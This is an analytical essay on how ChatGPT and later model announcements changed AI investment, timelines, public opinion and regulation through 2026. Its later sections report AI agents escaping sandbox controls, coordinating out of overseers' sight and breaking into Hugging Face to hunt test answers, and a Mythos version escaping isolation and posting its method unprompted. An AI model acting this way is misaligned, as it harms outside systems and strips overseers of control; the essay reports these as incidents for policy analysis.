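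Christiano had objected that if every cause got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the whole boom. He later noticed that this was flawed because some causes raise investment while others lower it, so their effects partly cancel out. For independent causes, statisticians add the squares of the effects, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

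$10 billion is a 2% to 5% increase on Habryka's total. Christiano was happy to accept that figure, and guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if investment rose for only one year. His range of one to four weeks was for the whole release.

Habryka's estimate was higher largely because Habryka guessed that the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, since more of it would go directly towards AGI. Habryka also expected the initial investment to attract more, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. A small chance of a large effect can raise the average a lot. For example, if a release has a 90% chance of bringing AGI forward by three weeks and a 10% chance of bringing it forward by 18 months, the average is more than ten weeks.

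Christiano's estimate was lower largely because he thought that GPT-4, which came out 15 weeks later, would have alerted people to AI's potential if ChatGPT hadn't. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, withholding ChatGPT would have delayed the boom by 15 weeks at most. It would probably have delayed AGI by less, since developers were already training larger models with the money they had. An estimate of 16 weeks only makes sense if ChatGPT did something that GPT-4 could not have done later, such as drawing in a competitor that would otherwise never have entered.

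A similar argument took place in the comments on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI, a concept close to AGI, forward by three to five months, mostly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Karnofsky thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months earlier brings transformative AI forward by the same number of months.

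The commenter replied that transformative AI would arrive sooner by at least the product's head start, because earlier products bring earlier investment and talent, and because AI speeds up AI research. Karnofsky answered that other striking demonstrations would almost certainly have attracted the same investment and talent before transformative AI arrived, so attracting them three months earlier should bring it forward by no more than three months.

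Karnofsky also suggested that investment might depend on how long people have been excited about AI, in which case the boom dates from ChatGPT's release. Or it might depend on how impressive the best available AI is, in which case ChatGPT's timing hardly mattered as long as GPT-4 came out when it did. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Christiano did not show how he got from 2–5% to one or two weeks, but a short calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the inputs to AI, such as money or chips, multiply by G every year, and an event permanently raises them by a fraction d. Any milestone that takes a fixed amount of these inputs then arrives sooner by

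years gained = ln(1 + d) / ln(G)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is simply the time that ordinary growth would have needed to produce the same increase. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 5% increase is worth 0.049 / 0.916 = 0.053 years, or about 19 days, and a 2% increase is worth about 8 days.

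The answer depends on which input matters most for progress. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year (G) | Days gained from a 2% increase | Days gained from a 5% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | 1.72 | 13 | 33 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 8 | 19 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 | 6 | 14 |
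| Computing power used to train a frontier language model | 5 | 4 | 11 |

The same increase in an input saves less time when that input is growing quickly, because the industry would soon have reached that level anyway. Extra money also saves less time if algorithms improve regardless of what investors do, because progress then depends less on money.

The formula also assumes that the increase lasts. If ChatGPT added $10 billion to a total of $200 billion in 2023, and investment grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have to add $25 billion in 2024 and more than $60 billion in 2025 for the formula to hold. A single payment of $10 billion would soon stop mattering, because after three years of such growth the industry would spend that much in little more than a day.

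Habryka's total may have been too high. One commenter calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI, with $2 of equipment for every $1 of salaries, each would need about 55,000 people working on it, out of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 employees. Later figures partly support this doubt. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* put the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. That implies roughly $140 billion a year in early 2023, including Amazon's warehouses but not salaries. The smaller the total, the more an extra $10 billion speeds up AI. If the industry invested only $100 billion in 2023, $10 billion was a 10% increase, enough to bring AI about 38 days sooner.

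The formula also gives the permanent increase needed to produce a given speedup. With G at 2.5, Christiano's one to four weeks correspond to an increase of about 2% to 7%, and Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks to one of 15% to 32%. Habryka guesses that this money counted three to five times as much, which would make an increase of 2–5% equivalent to one of 6–25%, or 3 to 13 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from follow-on investment and the small chance of a much larger effect.

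### A higher level or faster growth

An event that makes inputs grow faster every year brings AGI forward far more than one that raises their level once. If inputs grow 2.5-fold a year and AGI takes 1,000 times today's inputs, it is about seven and a half years away. A one-time 5% increase in inputs would bring it forward by 19 days. Raising the yearly growth factor by 5%, from 2.5 to 2.625, would bring it forward by about four and a half months, because the extra 5% compounds every year.

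| Size of the increase | Days gained if the level rises once | Days gained if growth rises and AGI takes 10 times today's inputs | Days gained if growth rises and AGI takes 1,000 times today's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 19 | 58 |
| 5% | 19 | 46 | 139 |
| 10% | 38 | 86 | 259 |

Chip sales since ChatGPT's release look more like a one-time jump, since they surged in 2023 and then grew more slowly. If they had grown only 2.5-fold that year, as they have since, they would have taken another eleven and a half months to reach the same level. That is a rough upper limit on how much time the unusual part of the surge could have saved, whatever its causes. If AGI's arrival depended only on chip sales, ChatGPT would account for 2% to 8% of that time by Christiano's estimate and 16% to 32% by Habryka's. I think 2% looks low given how abruptly Google changed its plans, but 32% looks high for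 a lasting effect because GPT-4 would probably have prompted many of the same purchases within months.

Capital spending looks more like a lasting rise in growth. Epoch AI estimates that spending by the same five companies grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Spending stayed on this trend in the first quarter of 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) recorded $156.1 billion, against a projection of $155.1 billion. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that quarterly spending had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. But Epoch AI's trend starts after the launch, so it can't show how much growth changed.

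The computing power used to train frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year before ChatGPT, and the rate has not obviously changed since. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had sped up, and a 5% jump would be impossible to see in such data. ChatGPT's release could also have had a large effect without changing the trend, if growth would otherwise have slowed. Developers would take about eight months longer to reach 1,000 times today's computing power at fourfold yearly growth than at fivefold.

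That kind of slowdown is plausible, because the leading developers have been growing faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may use so much of that supply that they can grow only as fast as chip production. Without the boom in chip sales, they might have reached that point already.

Measured AI capabilities began improving faster only well after ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT came out. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete half the time, sped up by 40% that October. In a separate test, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted results they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration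 in three of four measures, and two separate straight lines generally fitted them best.

Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. ChatGPT's success may have helped pay for that research. But OpenAI might have developed reasoning models at about the same time without ChatGPT, so the acceleration is weak evidence that ChatGPT's release caused a lasting rise in the rate of progress.

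AI has since begun to speed up its own development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its successors. If progress depends only on how capable AI already is, this speedup does not multiply any head start that ChatGPT gave the industry, contrary to what the commenter on Karnofsky's post believed. A developer that reaches one level of capability two weeks early will reach every later level two weeks early too, even though the levels come closer together. The head start grows only if the release also changed something lasting, such as the number of developers, and it shrinks if progress has to wait for things like new power stations.

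### Whether slower progress would have lasted

Christiano's overhang argument implies that faster progress later would cancel out most of the delay from making AI less useful, because investment would rise rapidly once people noticed how good the models had become.

A hypothetical example shows why underestimating AI could be worse for safety even if AGI arrives later. In one world, people understand AI from the start, and investment grows 2.5-fold a year. In another, they underestimate it at first, so investment grows only 1.5-fold in the first year, then fourfold a year once they notice. Suppose AI becomes useful for studying dangerous behaviour when investment reaches twice its starting level, and becomes dangerous when investment reaches five times its starting level.

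| | People understand AI from the start | People notice after a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes useful for safety research | After 9 months | After 14.5 months |
| AI becomes dangerous | After 21 months | After 22.5 months |
| Time between the two | 12 months | 8 months |

By underestimating AI, the second world gains about six weeks in total but loses four months of the period when safety research is most productive. Christiano expects effects of this kind to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down, but he doesn't say they would outweigh those benefits.

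The catch-up may be slower than this example suggests, because companies cannot immediately buy everything that AI needs. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre using a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. If nobody had expected AI to be so useful, companies would have ordered fewer chips and started fewer data centres, so a sudden increase in investment would have run into shortages. There would still have been some room for a jump, because frontier developers could have outbid other companies for existing chips.

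An overhang also requires a technology that keeps improving while it gets little attention. Language models did this between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when OpenAI kept training better ones that few people tried. This is less true of progress that the boom itself paid for. If a lack of customers had stopped OpenAI from training its next model, there would have been no such model for investors to discover later.

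The effect also depends on how close AI spending is to its limit. Christiano's argument that early investment leaves less room for rapid growth later was hard to apply in 2022, when developers were nowhere near that limit. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold in less than two years, so the limit may be much closer now. AI capital spending is already so high that Epoch AI thinks speeding up the construction of computing capacity would take dramatic economic changes. If AGI is still some years away, the early boom may have used up growth that would otherwise have come at a more dangerous time. But if AGI arrives before spending levels off, the boom will mostly have made it come sooner.

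Christiano made this argument to defend research on RLHF, and it doesn't necessarily justify releasing ChatGPT. Both made people more aware of what AI could do, but a release also shows competitors that millions of people want the product. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano suggested that more people entering the field probably mattered more than AI arriving weeks sooner, and this was also what worried Habryka most.

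### Early weeks and late weeks

Losing a week before powerful AI arrives may do little harm if safety researchers could not have done much with it. Christiano guesses that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In a footnote he added later, he argues that a wake-up call like ChatGPT coming a week sooner does no major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks from AI.

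Amodei makes a similar argument about the 2023 proposals to pause AI, which he thinks made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares using them to study the risks of AI agents with learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

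A pause in 2023 would have held back Amodei's company, so he had a reason to think it a bad idea. But he now supports slowing down even though his company has far more revenue to lose, which makes his view of the 2023 pause harder to dismiss as self-interest. That view also fits Christiano's belief that most effective safety work will need systems that are close to being dangerous.

The reply is that faster progress early on also makes the later period start sooner. If ChatGPT sped up AI progress by eight weeks, the models that Amodei finds so valuable to study arrived eight weeks sooner, and dangerous ones will too. How much this matters depends on whether safety work grows with the capability of the models or with time.

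For example, suppose 100 people do useful safety research at first, and their number doubles every year for six years, reaching 6,400 when AGI arrives. If the number grows because better models give researchers more to study, speeding up AI by a week early on loses a week's work by 100 people, because the later period starts sooner but lasts just as long. If growth instead depends on how quickly universities can train researchers, AGI arrives before the field has finished growing, and the same acceleration loses a week's work by 6,400 people, which is 64 times as much.

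Safety work depends on both capable models and time. A test for deception needs a model that can deceive, and waiting longer in 2018 would not have produced one. But protecting a data centre against foreign spies, passing a law or negotiating an inspection agreement takes months or years, and people can start before the dangerous models exist. Amodei's own plan relies heavily on this slower work. It calls for independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, common standards among democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian ones. Even if researchers would have learned little from more time with the models of 2023, governments could have used that time to prepare for those of 2026.

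Extra time would have helped people prepare only if they had known they needed to. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, AGI might have arrived a few weeks later, but many officials would also have started thinking about it up to 15 weeks later.

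## How visible capabilities speed public concern and regulation

A striking AI system can also make a catastrophe less likely if it alarms people early enough for them to act. Public concern gives officials a reason to respond, and an event such as a summit or a scandal gives them an opportunity. Officials then write rules or set up institutions, such as a public body that tests new models. These measures reduce risk only if developers have to comply and the measures are still in force when dangerous systems arrive. For example, if a new president abolishes a reporting requirement after 15 months, the requirement does little about a system that arrives in year three.

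The political scientist John Kingdon explained in the 1980s why such openings are rare. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently, and that major policy change becomes likely only when all three converge. He called these moments policy windows. A shocking event can open a window, but the window closes when attention moves elsewhere or new officials take over, so people who have a proposal ready benefit most.

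In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem fades, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. The public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution, then realises how much the solution would cost and gradually loses interest. Downs thought the alarm could still be useful, because institutions founded while people cared often keep working afterwards. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) made a similar argument about AI nearly two years before ChatGPT, suggesting that political moods could shift and make progress on AI policy much harder.

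### Public opinion after ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. According to its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

The 2022 survey took place in December, weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the next one in early August 2023. Between the two surveys, GPT-4 came out, Bing's chatbot misbehaved, and newspapers wrote about AI for months. The polls can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of these later events.

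Survey results suggest that many people changed their minds about AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that concern rose by 16 points, to 47%, among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. Because people who had heard a lot were less worried, average concern would have fallen if people had only moved into that group from the other, without either group becoming more worried.

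Downs's cycle implies a decline after 2023, and there hasn't been one. But Downs was writing about attention, and people can stay worried about AI for years without thinking about it when they vote. The question is also about daily life, so people may be worrying about their privacy rather than a catastrophe.

More surprisingly, the figure barely changed after the events of spring 2026. It was 50% in 2025 and 52% in late June 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. Reuters/Ipsos asked more directly about danger in a poll that September, and 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, while 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Without earlier answers to the same questions, though, these results don't show that opinion had changed.

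### What governments did in 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No frontier developer paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI less than four months later. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, so officials were now hearing the warning from the people building the technology.

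Britain's government changed course the most visibly. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the government's March 2023 white paper put growth ahead of addressing emerging risks but acknowledged that developments such as ChatGPT could change that balance. By November, the government was hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and had set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. However, Britain still did not pass a law to regulate those models.

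On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the US government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Two days later, the government announced its own AI Safety Institute.

The European Union was already working on a law, the AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that set duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

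| Response in 2023 | What had become of it by 2026 |
|---|---|
| US executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025; still tests models |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Became the AI Security Institute in 2025; still tests models |
| International summits | Continue, with less emphasis on safety |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Have applied since August 2025 |
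| EU rules for high-risk uses of AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The postponement comes from an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It affects the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which matter less for catastrophic risk than the rules for general-purpose models. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must assess systemic risks before putting a model on the market, and may go ahead only if those risks are acceptable. The European Commission's power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

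The summits' focus changed along with their names. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" at the 2025 Paris summit. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk.

This is roughly what Downs would have predicted. The two institutes still existed after the enthusiasm that led to their creation had faded, although both dropped the word "safety" from their names. The American order was easier to undo than the European law, because a president can revoke an order with a signature.

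### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, the Trump administration seemed unlikely to regulate frontier AI, especially in cooperation with Anthropic. In February, it ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

In late March, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had accidentally left public, including a draft announcement of a new model. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that the leak led Anthropic to bring its official announcement forward to 7 April. Anthropic said that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write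 programs to exploit these flaws, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that it did so on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, under its Project Glasswing programme. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in widely used free software, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

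The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but thought the people panicking about its implications were right, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. In a more independent check, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

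Officials acted before that evaluation. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of America's largest banks to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to make sure the banks were protecting their systems against Mythos and models like it. The Bank of Canada met Canadian banks that Friday, and British regulators began urgent talks with the country's cybersecurity agency.

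OpenAI was already finalising a similar model when Anthropic made its announcement. On 23 April, OpenAI gave thousands of vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws. The following week, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. It was concerned that the model could be misused and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without slowing the model down for the government.

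### From hands-off to a voluntary review

By early May the administration was considering government checks on new models before release, which AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) described as a sharp reversal. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said developers might have to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA, America's drug regulator, can keep a medicine off the market.

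The order officials drafted was much milder. Companies could volunteer to show their models to the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called that morning to pass on fears that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and help China. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

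He signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR (2026) noted that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, and that some people in the industry had wanted 14. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the National Security Agency use secret tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Most of its other provisions strengthen the government's own computer security.

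PPC Land overstated the similarity when it described the order as a revival of the safety review Trump had abolished in 2025. Biden's order required companies to report their test results, while Trump's asks them to hand over a model voluntarily. Outsiders also could not easily judge how well the new system worked. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

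### An 18-day ban

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. It gave selected organisations a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone.

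The government gave few reasons for the directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the method used to find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but officials published no evidence against its account. The company also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

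More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best tools away from people who defend computers. A lawyer quoted anonymously in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) worried that, in the longer term, developers would have less reason to volunteer for testing if it could lead to a sudden ban.

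The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to. The administration was now deciding case by case who could use frontier models, without a law written for that purpose.

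### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

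OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the break-in began as a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than the company uses in its products. Agents that were stuck on their tasks got around the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from one another. They left each other messages on an internal OpenAI service, divided the work, and broke into outside systems to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and at least one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised.

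Impossible tasks seem to have made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI had also missed an early sign. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not see the significance of this.

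The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot". It delayed training runs for frontier models, isolated its test systems more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning.

Amodei cited the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors as two reasons for the whole industry to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's. Although Amodei runs a competitor to OpenAI, he acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

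### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

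Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility without regulation. The text is consistent with either view because it mentions possible future laws without saying what they should require.

The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as intended. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said they would also develop "robust internal controls", according to The Straits Times. An auditor can find problems that a company would prefer to ignore, but under a voluntary agreement the company can still release the model.

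### Showing ability and showing failure

Officials learned from Mythos what an AI could do for whoever controlled it, and governments responded mainly by trying to secure computers and limit who could use such models. The June order covers models that are good at hacking but contains nothing about models that act against their developers' wishes. Officials learned that a developer did not fully control its AI from the Hugging Face incident. The Accord that followed dealt with what happens inside AI companies, which matters more for the risk of losing control.

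A failure is also less likely than an impressive capability to tempt rivals. A company that sees a model find thousands of security flaws may want one of its own, but no company wants agents that break into another firm's servers. The clearest restraint in 2026 came from OpenAI, which delayed its own training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos but kept developing new models.

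The distinction has limits. OpenAI's agents could not have broken into Hugging Face if they had been less capable. Mythos had also shown troubling behaviour before its announcement. When researchers asked an early version to escape from an isolated computer and contact one of them, it succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic published this in April, but the emergency meetings were about security flaws, so the failure during a test apparently alarmed officials less than the threat to banks.

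It is also hard to say how much of the Accord was due to the Hugging Face incident. By then Anthropic had reported its own incidents, local opposition to data centres was growing, and elections were five weeks away. Officials who had spent the spring worrying about Mythos were probably quicker to take the incident seriously than they would have been a year earlier.

### When alarm feeds the race

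The attention that leads to protective policy can also intensify a race. Within weeks of announcing Mythos, Anthropic was considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, and it justified raising money partly by saying it needed more computing power to offer the model widely. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that on 5 June, three days after signing the order on voluntary review, Trump issued a memorandum to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". He had delayed the review because he feared losing America's lead.

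Whether a demonstration does more good than harm probably depends on when it happens. In 2022 few investors or executives had made up their minds about chatbots, so ChatGPT could change their plans a great deal. By April 2026 investment was already under way and OpenAI had nearly finished a model like Mythos, so the announcement could do less to speed anyone up. Protection could still improve a lot, because no federal law required developers to control catastrophic risks. California had a law, but CMS points out that it doesn't prohibit the release of a catastrophically risky model and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

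This makes Mythos look better than ChatGPT on balance, but not clearly good, because the extra investment was real while most of the protection was voluntary. A few of the benefits would survive a change in policy under the next president, though. For example, if a bank fixes a flaw that Mythos found, attackers can't use that flaw later.

### Whether regulators would have acted anyway

Some governments were planning to regulate AI before ChatGPT was released. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls China an often overlooked first mover on AI regulation. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) reports that EU negotiators spent over two years on the AI Act before reaching agreement. The version that EU governments adopted on 6 December 2022 included general-purpose AI, but ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too recently to have been the reason.

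But that version left most of the details for later. The European Parliament added specific duties for the models behind chatbots in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already well known. The EU would almost certainly have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT, but the part that applies to frontier developers would probably have been weaker.

Britain is better evidence that demonstrations matter, because its government went from a white paper focused on growth to a summit on AI safety in under eight months. The American reversal in 2026 was even faster, and Hassett named Mythos when he explained the new order's purpose. Other motives contributed. GMF's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes the change partly to the approaching elections, and shortly before the cancelled signing, more than 60 of Trump's allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

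Christiano argued that ChatGPT only brought forward a boom that GPT-4 would have started anyway, and the same reasoning applies to protective measures. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release models like Mythos within six to eighteen months. If he was right, the announcement gave defenders and officials at most that much extra time, and perhaps only weeks, given how far along OpenAI was. But the next developer might have said less about the danger, in which case officials would have learned of it from a product launch or an attack.

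### Weeks for rivals, years for law

Investors and competitors usually react sooner than governments, because they can act without anyone's agreement.

| Event | Response | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Investors favour companies whose work it could speed up | Within 2 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | Google declares a "code red" | About 3 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | Biden's executive order | 11 months |
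| ChatGPT's release | EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 32 months |
| ChatGPT's release | EU can fine developers who break them | 44 months |
| Mythos announcement | Emergency meeting with American banks | Same day |
| Mythos announcement | Trump's order on voluntary review | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI admits its role in the Hugging Face break-in | White House Accord | 10 weeks |

Governments acted much faster in 2026 than in 2023, partly because they could use what they had built in the meantime. Britain's institute could already test a model's hacking skills. Its American counterpart had agreements with frontier developers to test their models before release. Mythos also posed a specific threat to the security of banks, which already had powerful regulators.

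But the quick responses were mostly meetings and promises. Governments can impose a binding rule quickly when an existing law happens to fit. Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to block ChatGPT four months after its release, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 three days after it came out. Both agencies were using powers meant for other purposes, and both lifted their restrictions in less than a month, once the companies had made some changes.

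Frazier and Rozenshtein think the main drawback of having no settled process is that, when a serious attack comes, a White House under intense pressure will improvise something far harsher than the review it nearly abandoned in May. They would prefer rules that people can debate in advance.

The EU had already written such rules, and they covered models that nobody had built yet. CMS saw little doubt that Mythos would count as posing systemic risk. But the rules apply mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market, and it was unclear whether they covered Mythos, which Anthropic was sharing with a few dozen selected partners. The Commission's AI Office was largely left out of the early discussions about Mythos. On 1 June, nearly eight weeks after Bessent had summoned the banks, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to the model.

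## Whether the most visible capabilities are the dangerous ones

The effect of AI demonstrations on risk depends partly on which capabilities outsiders get to see. Governments could respond to Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic told them about it, but they could not have responded to a model that stayed secret, however dangerous it was.

A capability's *visibility* is how many people outside the developer notice it, and how easily. Salient capabilities are the highly visible ones. A capability's *hazard* is how directly it could contribute to a catastrophe. The ability to write sonnets has almost no hazard, while the ability to design a deadlier virus would be highly hazardous because only a few steps would separate the design from mass deaths.

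The table gives a rough placement of some examples as of late 2026.

| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| High visibility | Fluent chat; video generation | Finding software flaws |
| Low visibility | Falling pretraining loss | Automated AI research; help with biological weapons |

These placements are judgements. Video generation can help with fraud and propaganda, but it is hard to see how it would kill a million people. Finding software flaws would have been in the bottom row before April 2026.

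Automated AI research means using AI to improve AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Most of this research happens inside companies, where the public can't see it.

Developers also worry that AI could help people make or use biological weapons. Amodei lists bioterrorism among the serious risks from AI, and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, mentions engineered pathogens. Ordinary users see little of this ability because developers try to block such requests and because a convincing public demonstration would help attackers.

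Pretraining loss fits the table badly. It measures how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A lower loss is harmless in itself, but a model that predicts text better tends to be better at almost everything else, including the abilities in the right-hand column.

### A change outsiders could not see

People outside AI companies judge models largely by how easy they are to use and how startling their results look. ChatGPT, for example, owed much of its fame to a free and convenient website. Pretraining offers neither convenience nor startling results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls it "boring" and notes that training models to reason and building software for AI agents got most of the attention, even though both rely on what a model learns in pretraining.

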